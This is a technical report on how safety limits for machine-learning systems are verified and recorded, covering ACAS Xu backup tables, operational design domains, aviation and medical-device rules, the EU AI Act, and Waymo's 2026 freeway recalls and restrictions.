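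### Speeds, timing and decision boundaries

The proof covers only a small part of the table. Damour and colleagues fixed the aircraft's own speed at 438 feet per second and the intruder's at 414 (about 260 and 245 knots). They also set the time until loss of vertical separation to zero, as if the two aircraft were already at similar heights. They say these speeds are usually the worst case, since the advice is similar when an aircraft flies more slowly. This gives reason to expect similar results at other speeds but doesn't prove them.

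If both speeds vary, the number of boxes rises to 36.8 million. The paper prints this as "36,784.10⁶", which looks like 36.8 billion, but the comma is almost certainly a French decimal comma. The paper lists 12 values for each speed, which gives 11 intervals, and 304,000 × 11 × 11 is 36.784 million. If the exact solvers needed the same average time per box, they would take 5,800 to 7,600 hours, or eight to ten months, on the same equipment. Developers could split this work among many computers, but boxes with five varying inputs are harder to analyse than boxes with three. Including the vertical timing would multiply the work again.

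The backup also grows when only one input is fixed. For that case, Boniol and colleagues cite a later estimate of about 65 MB for the networks and backup that replace one of the five tables. That is about 7% of the original table's 944 MB, so the method still saves a lot of memory, though far less than one would expect from the figures for the simplified problem.

The requirement is looser where the table's advice changes. In 87% of the 304,000 boxes, the table gives the same advisory at every corner, and the network has to match it. In the other 13%, the table gives different advisories at different corners, and the network may output any of them. If one corner has "strong left" and another "strong right", either turn satisfies the requirement at every point in the box. Some freedom is unavoidable because the table doesn't list the points between corners, but it applies where the choice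 of advisory is most delicate.

### Backup tables for the open-source version

The 2021 work did not include the details needed to reproduce it. Christensen and his colleagues at the German Aerospace Center have since published a complete implementation for HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents. Both are simplified open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X.

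Christensen and colleagues ran each network on every situation listed in the table, instead of using boxes, and stored the correct advisory wherever the network was wrong. This needs no solver because the number of listed situations is finite.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Listed situations per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
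| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the backup table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The VCAS networks are wrong in only 2.23% of situations, but those take about 814,000 entries in the backup table, which uses more than 99% of the memory. Much of that memory is due to the storage format, which uses about 280 bytes per entry. The researchers estimate that a more compact format would reduce the total to about 20 MiB. Both systems answer in less than a tenth of a millisecond on a desktop processor, and the time limit is one second.

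In this design, a worse network makes the system larger but not less safe. A network that was always wrong would need a backup containing the whole table. Developers can therefore choose a network based on how much memory the system will need, without weighing accuracy against safety.

The guarantee of correct advice applies only at the listed points. In flight, the system rounds every measurement to the nearest point before using the network or the backup. HCAS lists directions in steps of 9°, so rounding can shift the intruder's apparent direction by up to 4.5°. An intruder 10,000 feet away can therefore appear nearly 800 feet to the side of its true position. According to Christensen and colleagues, the original systems reduce such errors by interpolating between the points, but Boniol and colleagues describe ACAS Xu as using the nearest point. The 2021 proof covers the space between the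 points but is looser there.

HCAS is also much simpler than the real system. It fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second, or about 118 knots. Christensen and colleagues calculate that dividing the full range of conditions for ACAS Xu about as finely would give some 1.2 billion situations per network. If a network still got 0.35% of them wrong, its backup would need about 4.2 million entries, compared with about 190 now. They present their results as a demonstration of the method and warn against using them to estimate the size of a certified system.

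### When the table is wrong

Both hybrids treat the table as correct, so they reproduce any mistakes in it. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) checked the table of a related system for airliners. They worked out mathematically which advisories would keep two aircraft apart, then compared these with the table's advice. They proved parts of the table safe, but also found situations where following it could bring the aircraft within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, which counts as a near mid-air collision. Some of these cases may be harmless in practice, since the analysis assumed that the intruder flies straight and that no later advisory corrects the first.

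Boniol and colleagues tested the ACAS Xu tables against ten properties that experts expected the system to have. Four fail on at least one of the five tables. Other researchers had already proved these properties for some, but not all, of the 45 neural networks. A network might therefore behave as the experts wanted where the table does not. The hybrid would treat this as a network error and use the table's advice.

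The choice of reference is still defensible for certification because the tables belong to a published standard that aviation authorities recognise, so an assessor who accepts them has a definite requirement to check against. Damour and colleagues nevertheless question in their safety argument whether agreement with the standard is enough, and they answer with simulations that compare the new system with the original. Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) developed the argument further in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, using a draft of the coming aviation standard for machine learning.

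### With a reference, and without one

Developers can also compress a complete table of correct advice without a neural network. Boniol and colleagues turned each of the five tables into a decision diagram, a branching sequence of yes-or-no questions about the binary digits of the inputs. The diagram stores identical branches only once. Large areas of each table contain the same advice, so many branches merge, and each table shrinks from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB. Together, the five diagrams take about 12 MB and give the original advice at every listed point.

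Some of the reduction comes from discarding the costs and keeping only the selected advisory. The diagrams therefore can't handle several intruders at once, because ACAS Xu has to combine the costs for each intruder. The hybrid has no proven advantage with several intruders, since its proof also covers only the advisory. For a single intruder, the diagrams remove much of the reason for using a network.

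In ACAS Xu, the table defines the right answers, so developers can check the network against it to find the regions where the network fails. The system then uses the table in those regions. Nobody could write such a table for camera images, so developers of the runway and pedestrian detectors can't list every region where a detector fails or store the right answers for those regions.

The glucose networks for the artificial pancreas are an intermediate case. Nobody has a table of correct predictions for them, but the rule that more insulin must not raise the predicted glucose is precise enough to check box by box. Developers could list the boxes where a network breaks the rule, and the pump could check its readings and dose records to detect when they fall in one. It could then reject the network's prediction, but it would have no correct prediction to use instead.

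## Recording the limits for assessors, operators and users

The hybrid collision-avoidance system stores its own limits, so pilots don't have to remember which of the 304,000 boxes need the table. Most limits also depend on people. If a vehicle must not run in fog, developers have to design it with that restriction, assessors have to approve it on that condition, and operators have to keep it parked when fog forms. These people work from different documents, and a limit missing from one document may never reach the person who needs it.

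### One limit in five documents

In an invented example, a driverless baggage tractor crosses an airport apron at up to 25 km/h and uses a camera to detect people in its path. Its developers find that the detector misses too many people in dense fog, so they decide that the tractor should not be used when visibility is below 50 metres.

| Document | Entry | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | In visibility of 50 m or more, the detector shall miss at most 1 in 1,000 people within 20 m. Below 50 m, the tractor shall stop and stay stopped. | Developers |
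| ODD | Visibility at the tractor: 50 m or more permitted, less than 50 m excluded | Test engineers, designers of other components |
| Test report | Results for each band of visibility, including 50 to 100 m | Assessors |
| Safety case | One claim about the miss rate at 50 m or more, another about stopping in denser fog | Assessors, airport authority |
| Operator's manual | Do not use below 50 m visibility; who checks, with which instrument, and what to do if fog forms during a run | Dispatchers, ground crew |

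If the requirement omits the limit, nobody has a reason to fit a fog sensor or program the tractor to stop, and the dispatcher has to watch for fog alone. If the ODD omits it, a permissive reading allows any fog, and the engineers who choose test conditions have no reason to look for mist at 60 m.

An omission from the test report is harder to notice. Suppose the tractor completed 6,000 independent test runs without missing anyone, but only 50 of them were in visibility between 50 and 100 m. The full set of runs easily supports the limit of 1 in 1,000, but the 50 misty runs only support a miss rate below about 6%, nearly 60 times the limit. An assessor who sees only the total would approve the 50 m boundary with almost no evidence for it.

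If the safety case omits the limit, it claims more than the evidence supports, and a second, foggier airport might buy the tractor because of that claim. The dispatcher will still send the tractor out in fog if the limit is missing only from the manual, even though the engineers and assessors have done their work.

The documents also have to use the same definition of visibility. Airports often report runway visual range, the distance at which a pilot can see the runway's markings or lights. Lights are visible through fog from farther away than an unlit person, so a runway visual range of 100 m does not mean that the tractor is within its limit.

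The correct value for a limit can differ between the ODD and the software. If the ODD requires at least 50 m of visibility and the tractor's fog sensor may read up to 20% too high, the software has to stop the tractor whenever the reading falls below 60 m. Without a note that explains the difference, a later maintainer could change the 60 to match the ODD and remove the margin.

A recorded limit also has no force unless its readers have a duty to follow it. US aviation rules, for example, prohibit anyone from flying an aircraft without complying with the operating limitations in its approved flight manual. A limitation printed only in a training handbook or sales brochure would not create that duty.

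### How a safety case states the limit

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method from the University of York for building the safety case of a learned component. It has six stages:

1. Scoping: developers establish which system safety requirements the component must help to meet, and in what system and environment.
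2. Requirements: they translate these into measurable requirements on the model.
3. Data: they specify and collect data that suit those requirements.
4. Learning: they train a model and test it internally.
5. Verification: they check the model on data that the development team has not seen.
6. Deployment: they integrate the model into the system and test the result.

Each stage ends with a piece of the argument, and developers may go through the stages several times. Hawkins and colleagues expect that verification may reveal conditions in which the component fails. The developers might then train a new model, collect more data, or reconsider the requirement itself, for example by introducing a limit such as 50 m.

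A written description of the operating environment is an input to the first stage and to the sixth, when the developers test the integrated system. The top claim of the argument is that the component satisfies its safety requirements "in the defined environment", so the domain is part of the claim from the start.

Later stages of development have to match the description of the operating domain. An X-ray system for British hospitals needs training images from the types of machine those hospitals use, and a car that drives at all hours needs data from sunlight, cloud, street lighting and dark rural roads. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model for detecting acute kidney failure that was meant for both men and women, but 93.6% of its training data came from men. Restricting the model to male patients would have matched the data but excluded women, whom it was also meant to serve.

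Verifiers should report results in terms that a safety engineer can relate to the environment, such as rain, and not only as permitted changes to pixel values. In one example, a network that predicts stopping distances is safe in all but three of the tested weather combinations. The testers may then need more data around those three combinations to find the exact conditions in which it fails.

This argument is limited by a recorded assumption that the safety requirements given to the component are correct. The safety case for the whole system must justify that assumption. If the airport actually needs a tractor that works in 30 m visibility, no one can discover that from the argument about the detector.

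The wording of the claim matters most when the evidence covers only part of the intended environment. For the tractor, the developers could make three claims:

- In visibility of 50 m or more, the detector misses at most 1 in 1,000 people within 20 m.
- The fog sensor recognises visibility below 50 m, with a stated miss rate.
- Once the sensor has recognised it, the tractor stops within three seconds and does not restart until the fog clears.

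The first claim leaves out dense fog, and the other two explain why that is acceptable. Each claim needs its own evidence. If the developers have only the 50 misty runs, they don't have enough evidence for the first claim. They could either run about 3,000 tests in that band, or raise the boundary to 100 m and change all five documents.

Hawkins and colleagues present their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses diagrams to link each claim to its context, assumptions and evidence. A diamond under a box marks a part that developers have not yet completed. The diamond is an honest way to show that evidence about fog is still missing, but it gives an assessor no grounds to approve driving in fog.

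### Open problem reports

When aviation developers leave a known fault in a product, they record it in an open problem report. The American and European regulators publish parallel guidance on managing these reports, in AC 20-189 and AMC 20-189.

The guidance sorts open problem reports by their effect. The most serious class, "significant", covers problems that could contribute to a major or worse failure, or affect compliance with the operating rules. The lower classes cover problems that affect a function less seriously, then lapses in the development process and document errors that cannot affect a function. Applicants have to describe each problem, assess its effect, and justify leaving it open. The justification may rely on a mitigation such as an operating limitation.

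Suppose the tractor's detector fails to detect a person for 0.2 seconds whenever a strobe light flashes. At 25 km/h, the tractor travels 1.4 m in that time. If its braking distance allows for this, the developers could reasonably leave the report open. Frequent misses in fog could kill someone, so they could reasonably leave that report open only if a limit keeps the tractor out of fog.

The effect of a fault depends on the system around it, so a supplier often can't judge that effect alone. A company that sells the detector may regard poor performance in fog as minor because its other customers work indoors. It has to pass the report to the tractor's manufacturer, who knows where the tractor will run.

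Learned components also make it less clear what counts as a problem. If the requirement allows one miss in 1,000, individual misses are expected, and reporting each one would overwhelm the assessor. Repeated misses of people in one kind of jacket are worth reporting even if the overall rate is acceptable, because they reveal a weakness that somebody could mitigate.

### Aviation rules in 2026

European guidance on machine learning in aviation is still mostly provisional. In 2024, EASA published the second issue of its concept paper, which it described as a set of usable objectives but not definitive guidance. The agency can apply the paper to an individual project through a certification review item, a document that records what an applicant has to show. In the paper, EASA asks applicants to record operational limitations and assumptions along with the system's operational domain (OD), and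 to provide a way to monitor whether the machine-learning constituent's inputs stay inside its operational design domain (ODD).

In November 2025, EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 proposed turning this kind of guidance into formal specifications. It responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which Article 108 of the Act brings into aviation law. In a summary of its approach for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) states that applicants need evidence that a system works "within its declared operational domain", and that users and authorities need to know its limitations. EASA suggests that authorities ask what the boundaries of that domain are, what the system should not be used for, and how the operator will detect misuse, data drift and falling performance after deployment.

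The proposal has not yet become law. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes it as the first step of a longer rulemaking task. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of the concept paper for ten weeks of comment. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that work with little or no human supervision. In September, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular fields of aviation.

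The joint industry standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is also late. Aviation software has assurance levels from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E, for those with no effect on safety. The August 2025 draft covered models trained offline on labelled data, up to level C, where failure would be major but not hazardous. SAE International and EUROCAE were then working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. In its annual report that month, EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page shows it as a draft with a new target of 31 December 2026.

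The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started from individual products instead. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes the FAA's agreement with Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, on a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and the function is at level D, the lowest level at which failure has any safety effect. Collins submitted a description of the network and its ODD, an account of the training data and process, and test results. The FAA and Collins then recorded the agreed means of compliance in an issue paper, a document for questions that existing rules do not settle. The issue paper applies only to this network, and other applicants can use it only as a precedent.

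According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA defines a model's intended behaviour as its output for inputs inside the ODD and its unintended behaviour as its output for inputs outside it. A correct altitude recommendation is therefore unintended behaviour if the conditions are outside the ODD. The definition suits a safety argument because nobody has promised that outputs outside the ODD will be correct. It also makes the ODD part of what defines the product's function, so an applicant who leaves out a condition has misdescribed the product.

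*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) examines a harder case, a hypothetical level A system that uses cameras to steer an aircraft to the centre of the runway after touchdown. The FAA sponsored the work but has not adopted it as policy. The argument rests on three "overarching properties": the developers must have defined the right behaviour (intent), the product must behave that way under foreseeable operating conditions (correctness), and anything else it contains must not cause unacceptable harm (innocuity).

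Because of the word "foreseeable", developers can't exclude a condition from the ODD and then ignore it. Fog at an airport is foreseeable whether or not the ODD permits it, so they still have to define what the whole system does when fog arrives.

### Indications for use in medicine

For a medical device, the closest equivalent of an ODD is its indications for use. These state the condition the device diagnoses or treats and the patients it is intended for. The manufacturer proposes them, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges whether the evidence supports them.

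IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in April 2018, is a good example because its software gives a screening result without a doctor interpreting the images. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which can lead to blindness. Its original indications covered only adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and only one camera model, the Topcon NW400. The FDA also listed patients who should not be screened with it, including those with persistent vision loss or earlier laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye. It excluded pregnant patients because retinopathy can progress very quickly during pregnancy.

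These limits differ in who can check them. The software checks the quality of the photographs and rejects those it cannot use. A clinic can meet the camera requirement once, by buying the right model. A retinal photograph does not reliably show that a patient is pregnant, so staff have to ask every time.

In the trial that supported authorisation, the device found 173 of 198 patients with more than mild retinopathy (87.4%) and correctly gave a negative result for 556 of the 621 others (89.5%). These figures are averages across everyone in the trial. In draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA advised manufacturers of AI devices to report performance separately by characteristics such as sex, age, race and ethnicity. It also recommended that the labelling describe the data behind the device, its measured performance and its known limitations.

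Subgroup results can be very imprecise. Suppose 30 of the patients with retinopathy belong to one ethnic group and the device detects the disease in 26 of them. Its measured sensitivity for the group is 87%, about the same as for all patients, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 96%, so the device might miss nearly a third of cases in that group. A label that gives only the 87% would hide this uncertainty. Adding the number of patients would let a doctor judge how reliable the figure is.

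Manufacturers can then collect more data, report the uncertainty on the label, or exclude the group from the indications. Exclusion limits the manufacturer's claim to what the evidence supports, but it also denies the group a screening test, which may leave patients who would get no other eye examination worse off.

Indications restrict the manufacturer much more than the doctor. A company may not promote a device for uses outside its indications, but US law generally leaves doctors free to use an authorised device as they judge best for a patient. A pilot, by contrast, has to comply with the limitations in the flight manual.

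### Instructions for use under the AI Act

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear. They have to include:

- the intended purpose;
- the accuracy and robustness that the provider tested, with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them;
- circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that could create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights;
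- where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people and specifications for the input data;
- the measures for human oversight.

If the provider knew that fog reduces the tractor's accuracy, stating "accuracy 99.9%" would not be enough. The provider would also have to disclose the effect of fog and the risk that a dispatcher might send the tractor out in fog anyway.

Article 26 correspondingly requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to use it in accordance with the instructions. A hospital that buys a high-risk system therefore has a legal reason to read the instructions, whereas US doctors' freedom to depart from them provides no such reason.

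These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that select job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which in the 2024 text include medical devices. Separate product laws cover aircraft and cars, so Article 13 affects aviation only through rules such as those EASA has proposed.

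### Whether people follow a written limit

Airline landings provide some of the best evidence on whether operators follow recorded limits. Airlines set criteria for a stable approach, such as the right speed and rate of descent by a certain height above the runway. If an approach does not meet them, company rules require the crew to abandon the landing and go around. In its 2017 report on go-around decisions, the Flight Safety Foundation found that about 4% of approaches were unstable and that crews continued about 97% of these to a landing.

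These crews are trained and know the rule, but breaking off an approach takes time and fuel. Most unstable approaches also end safely, so crews learn that they can usually ignore the limit without harm. The rule may still help, since the other 96% of approaches met the criteria, and crews may plan their descents more carefully because of them. But it rarely makes a crew break off an approach once the aircraft is outside the limit.

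Private drivers have less training and may not read the manual. In 2016, a Tesla using its Autopilot driver-assistance system hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's design had let him use the automation in ways that went against Tesla's guidance and warnings. It recommended that carmakers build in safeguards to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. In 2019, another Tesla driver died in a similar collision at Delray Beach, Florida, and the board cited the company's failure to limit Autopilot to those conditions. A written warning was not a sufficient safeguard in either crash, although two crashes are too few to establish how often drivers ignore a limit.

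People also depart from written limits for good reasons. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated in 2006 that 21% of US prescriptions for a sample of common drugs were for uses outside the approved label. Some of these uses had good evidence, and a system that blocked them all would have harmed patients. However, 73% of the off-label prescriptions had little or no scientific support.

Automatic enforcement would help the tractor's operators. Suppose dense fog forms 20 times a year and dispatchers overlook it one time in ten. With only the manual, tractors would run in dense fog twice a year. If a fog sensor also stops the tractor and misses one fog in 100, this would happen once in 50 years, provided the two failures are independent. They may not be, because dispatchers who know that the tractor stops by itself have less reason to check. But even if dispatchers stopped checking, a tractor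 would run in dense fog only once in five years.

A sensor cannot be used to enforce a limit on something it cannot measure. For a limit that depends on pregnancy, for example, a clinic could program its screening software to require an answer about pregnancy before it analyses a photograph. Staff would be less likely to forget the question, but someone in a hurry could still click "no" without asking the patient.

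## Narrowing and widening the domain of driverless cars

A driverless taxi has no driver to obey or ignore a written limit, so its operator has to build each limit into the software, the maps or the dispatching. The operator can change a limit for the whole fleet within a day. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, changed limits this way repeatedly between November 2025 and November 2026, mostly to allow or stop freeway driving.

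### A year on and off the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes a Waymo engineering director saying that collisions at freeway speeds are more severe. Construction and police activity, which he said can also be different on freeways, both caused trouble within a year.

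Flooding caused the first recall of 2026. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected the water, slowed down and drove on. Waymo described the event in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and in places where faster roads had a raised risk of flooding. In May it filed a recall of all 3,791 vehicles.

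The freeway problems had also begun in April. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reviewed six events from 11 and 19 April in which its cars had driven past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. It restricted freeway driving until it had made some operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It recalled 3,871 vehicles and began installing new software on 16 June and resuming freeway driving on 25 June. According to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026), public freeway rides returned in Phoenix on 29 July, with other cities to follow.

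The new software did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo changed its software on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three more cars drove into coned-off lanes on 9 November.

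California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the order became public six days later. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo suspended public freeway rides in all its markets the day it received the order, but continued testing with trained specialists behind the wheel. Waymo then filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November, it was still working on a remedy and the rides had not resumed.

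Meanwhile, Waymo widened its California service area in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). By mid-November it had also added Torrance, Manhattan Beach and El Segundo, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). A domain can therefore grow in one attribute, such as place, while shrinking in another, such as road type.

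### Inside the domain, outside it or not mentioned

We need to know what Waymo had declared to judge these events. In 2021, when the DMV first allowed Waymo to charge for rides, the DMV announced that the cars could use roads with speed limits of up to 65 mph in parts of two counties, including in rain and light fog. That summary did not cover standing water or closed lanes, so the table relies partly on inference from the recall reports.

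| Event | What the cars did | Relation to the domain |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, from September 2025 | Stopped, then drove on too early | Failed inside it |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Detected water, slowed and continued | Failed inside it; Waymo excluded such conditions afterwards |
| Freeway closures, April to November 2026 | Drove past signs or between cones | Failed inside it, and so entered a closed road |
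| Police traffic break, November 2026 | Tried to pass the patrol cars | Failed inside it, or met a condition nobody had listed |

The freeway closures are the hardest events to classify. No driver may use a closed lane, so a car that enters one has surely left its domain. But the car made its mistake before it reached the cones, on an open freeway that it had permission to use. Calling these events domain exits would be technically correct but would leave out that the cause occurred inside the domain.

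The flood case is simpler. Waymo wrote that it had changed the approved scope of operation to exclude "additional operating conditions", so those conditions were within the scope when the car encountered the water. The new limit could protect later passengers, but the April event still counts as use within the domain.

### Why flooded roads and roadworks are hard to exclude

An instruction to avoid flooded roads is useful only if the car can tell which roads are flooded. Its cameras show the surface of the water, which looks much the same whether the water is 5 cm or 50 cm deep. The car must also respond correctly to what it detects. The car in April detected water that it might not be able to cross, but still failed to stop.

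Waymo instead used indirect signs of flooding in its interim measures. It added weather-related controls and changed its maps so that a car could avoid a risky road before detecting any water. Relying on indirect signs leads to both false alarms and missed floods. Suppose a city has flood alerts for 200 hours a year, and its roads flood for 10 hours, 8 of them during alerts. A company that stops service during every alert loses 192 hours in which the roads were passable, and its cars are still exposed to floods for 2 hours.

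In May, after the restrictions were in place, a car in Atlanta stopped in flood water and Waymo paused service in the city, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety*. The recall report gives no rainfall thresholds or list of roads, so an outsider can't tell whether the new limits allowed the car to be there.

Roadworks are difficult for other reasons. Highway agencies announce many closures in advance, and Waymo's June remedy included changes to better identify planned construction zones. But a crew can start late or move its cones during the night. A traffic break is even harder to map, because the patrol cars that close the road move along it with the traffic behind them.

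Waymo said that in the May incursions the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A better detector would help only with the first cause, because a car that detects the cones may still treat driving between them as the lesser danger. The remedy therefore changed the priorities as well as the recognition, and made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Slowing down on suspicion is sensible because it reduces the danger before the car is certain.

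A ban on all freeways requires only a map, and it reliably keeps driverless cars out of freeway construction zones as long as they obey the map. But it also rules out every freeway trip that would have met no closures. The cars then take longer routes on city streets, where they meet more pedestrians and junctions, so total risk may fall by less than the freeway risk that the ban removes.

### School buses, and whether to restrict hours or repair software

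US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. From September 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped correctly and then drove on while the arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August. Waymo had programmed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles, and the release changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, the software could treat a waiting car as blocking the school bus and move it out of the way.

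A software update had shrunk the region in which the cars behaved correctly, although their declared domain had not changed. No limit written in terms of weather or road type would have revealed this.

Waymo deployed a fix between 5 and 17 November 2025 and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations after the update and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the problem was solved. Waymo refused and continued to work on the software.

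The district's proposal had a practical advantage because a car can check the time without recognising a bus. It would also have worked immediately, whether or not the repair succeeded. However, it would have stopped service for more than eight hours every school day, or about 17% of the hours in a year, assuming 180 school days. Most trips in those hours never meet a stopped school bus, and some would have replaced trips by human drivers, who also sometimes pass school buses illegally. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers do this before deciding on the recall.

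Events since then have weakened Waymo's side of the argument. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had failed. Most of the violations occurred after Waymo deployed the repair, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. That count alone doesn't prove that the repair had no effect, because the fault had existed for only about two months before the repair, and about a year had passed since, with more cars on the road. Measuring the effect would require the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. But the repair did not eliminate the violations, and Waymo could have temporarily restricted hours while it collected evidence, as it restricted flood-prone roads the following spring.

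### Who sets the limits in California

The manufacturer proposes the domain. California's 2018 deployment rules required a manufacturer to describe the operational design domain in its application and certify that its vehicles could not drive themselves outside that domain. The manufacturer also had to identify common conditions in which the vehicles could not operate reliably, and the rules gave snow, fog, wet roads and construction zones as examples. The DMV had to approve a material change, such as a new area or road type, before the manufacturer could make it.

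A company may have permission to operate in an area without serving it. In November 2025 the California DMV allowed Waymo to operate across the whole Bay Area and nearly all of Southern California (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, 2025), but Waymo announced no timetable for most of the new territory. Paid rides also need approval from the California Public Utilities Commission, which in 2024 held up Waymo's expansion to Los Angeles for further review.

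The DMV's formal powers to restrict a company after deployment used to be blunt. After several incidents in 2023, the DMV asked Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor, to halve its driverless fleet, and Cruise agreed. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian that October, the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits.

Rules adopted on 28 April 2026 gave the DMV measures between a request and a suspension, including targeted restrictions on a fleet. While developing the rules, the DMV gave limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather as examples. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) links the November order to this power. The order restricts Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing but does not affect its service on city streets. *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that local officials also gained a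 way to keep driverless cars out of particular areas during emergencies.

The DMV based the freeway order on a finding of "imminent hazard to public safety", citing repeated incursions into zones where people were working. The order has no end date. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations. The DMV's public statement includes no failure rate or number of tests that would be enough.

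Under federal law, NHTSA does not approve a company's driving domain in advance, but it can investigate defects and require their repair. In its reply to Waymo's flood recall, NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the narrower domain as an interim remedy, marked the final remedy as "not supplied" and required an amended report. Waymo had reduced the danger by narrowing the domain, but it still had to explain how it would fix the cars.

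### Permitted domains in Britain, Germany and the UN rules

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the domain part of the legal test. The government can authorise a vehicle only if it is satisfied that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally in specified locations and circumstances. A company responsible for the vehicle's driving must keep it compliant, and the government can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027 and to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026. A pilot that resembles a taxi service also needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, which gives cities more influence than they have in California.

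Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires separate approvals for the vehicle and the area where it operates. The federal motor transport authority grants the vehicle an operating permit, and the responsible authority in each state approves a defined operating area on public roads. A vehicle technically capable of driving in Hamburg therefore still needs Hamburg's approval of the area. The law also requires a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate the vehicle remotely or authorise a manoeuvre it proposes.

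The United Nations' vehicle approval rules, which the United States does not apply, first allowed automated driving only in a narrow domain. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited and a physical barrier separates opposing traffic. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023. The system must detect when it is about to leave its permitted conditions and prompt the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, it must stop the car.

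A fixed list like this makes the permitted road type easy to check, but regulators have to amend it for every new use. In January 2026, a UN working party agreed a draft regulation for automated driving more generally, with a vote due that June. Under the draft, the manufacturer describes the domain and supports it with a safety case, which assessors examine. This approach is closer to California's and covers many more vehicles, but approval depends more on how well assessors can judge the manufacturer's argument.

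### What evidence a wider domain needs

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes four steps for extending its service to snow. The company first studies the conditions, since light snowfall, a whiteout and a patch of ice cause different problems. It next designs the system for them, for example by teaching it to distinguish snow, slush and ice and to drive more slowly when the tyres lose grip. It then validates the system on real roads, on closed courses and in simulation. Finally, it expands the service, with guidelines on when its cars may operate in local conditions.

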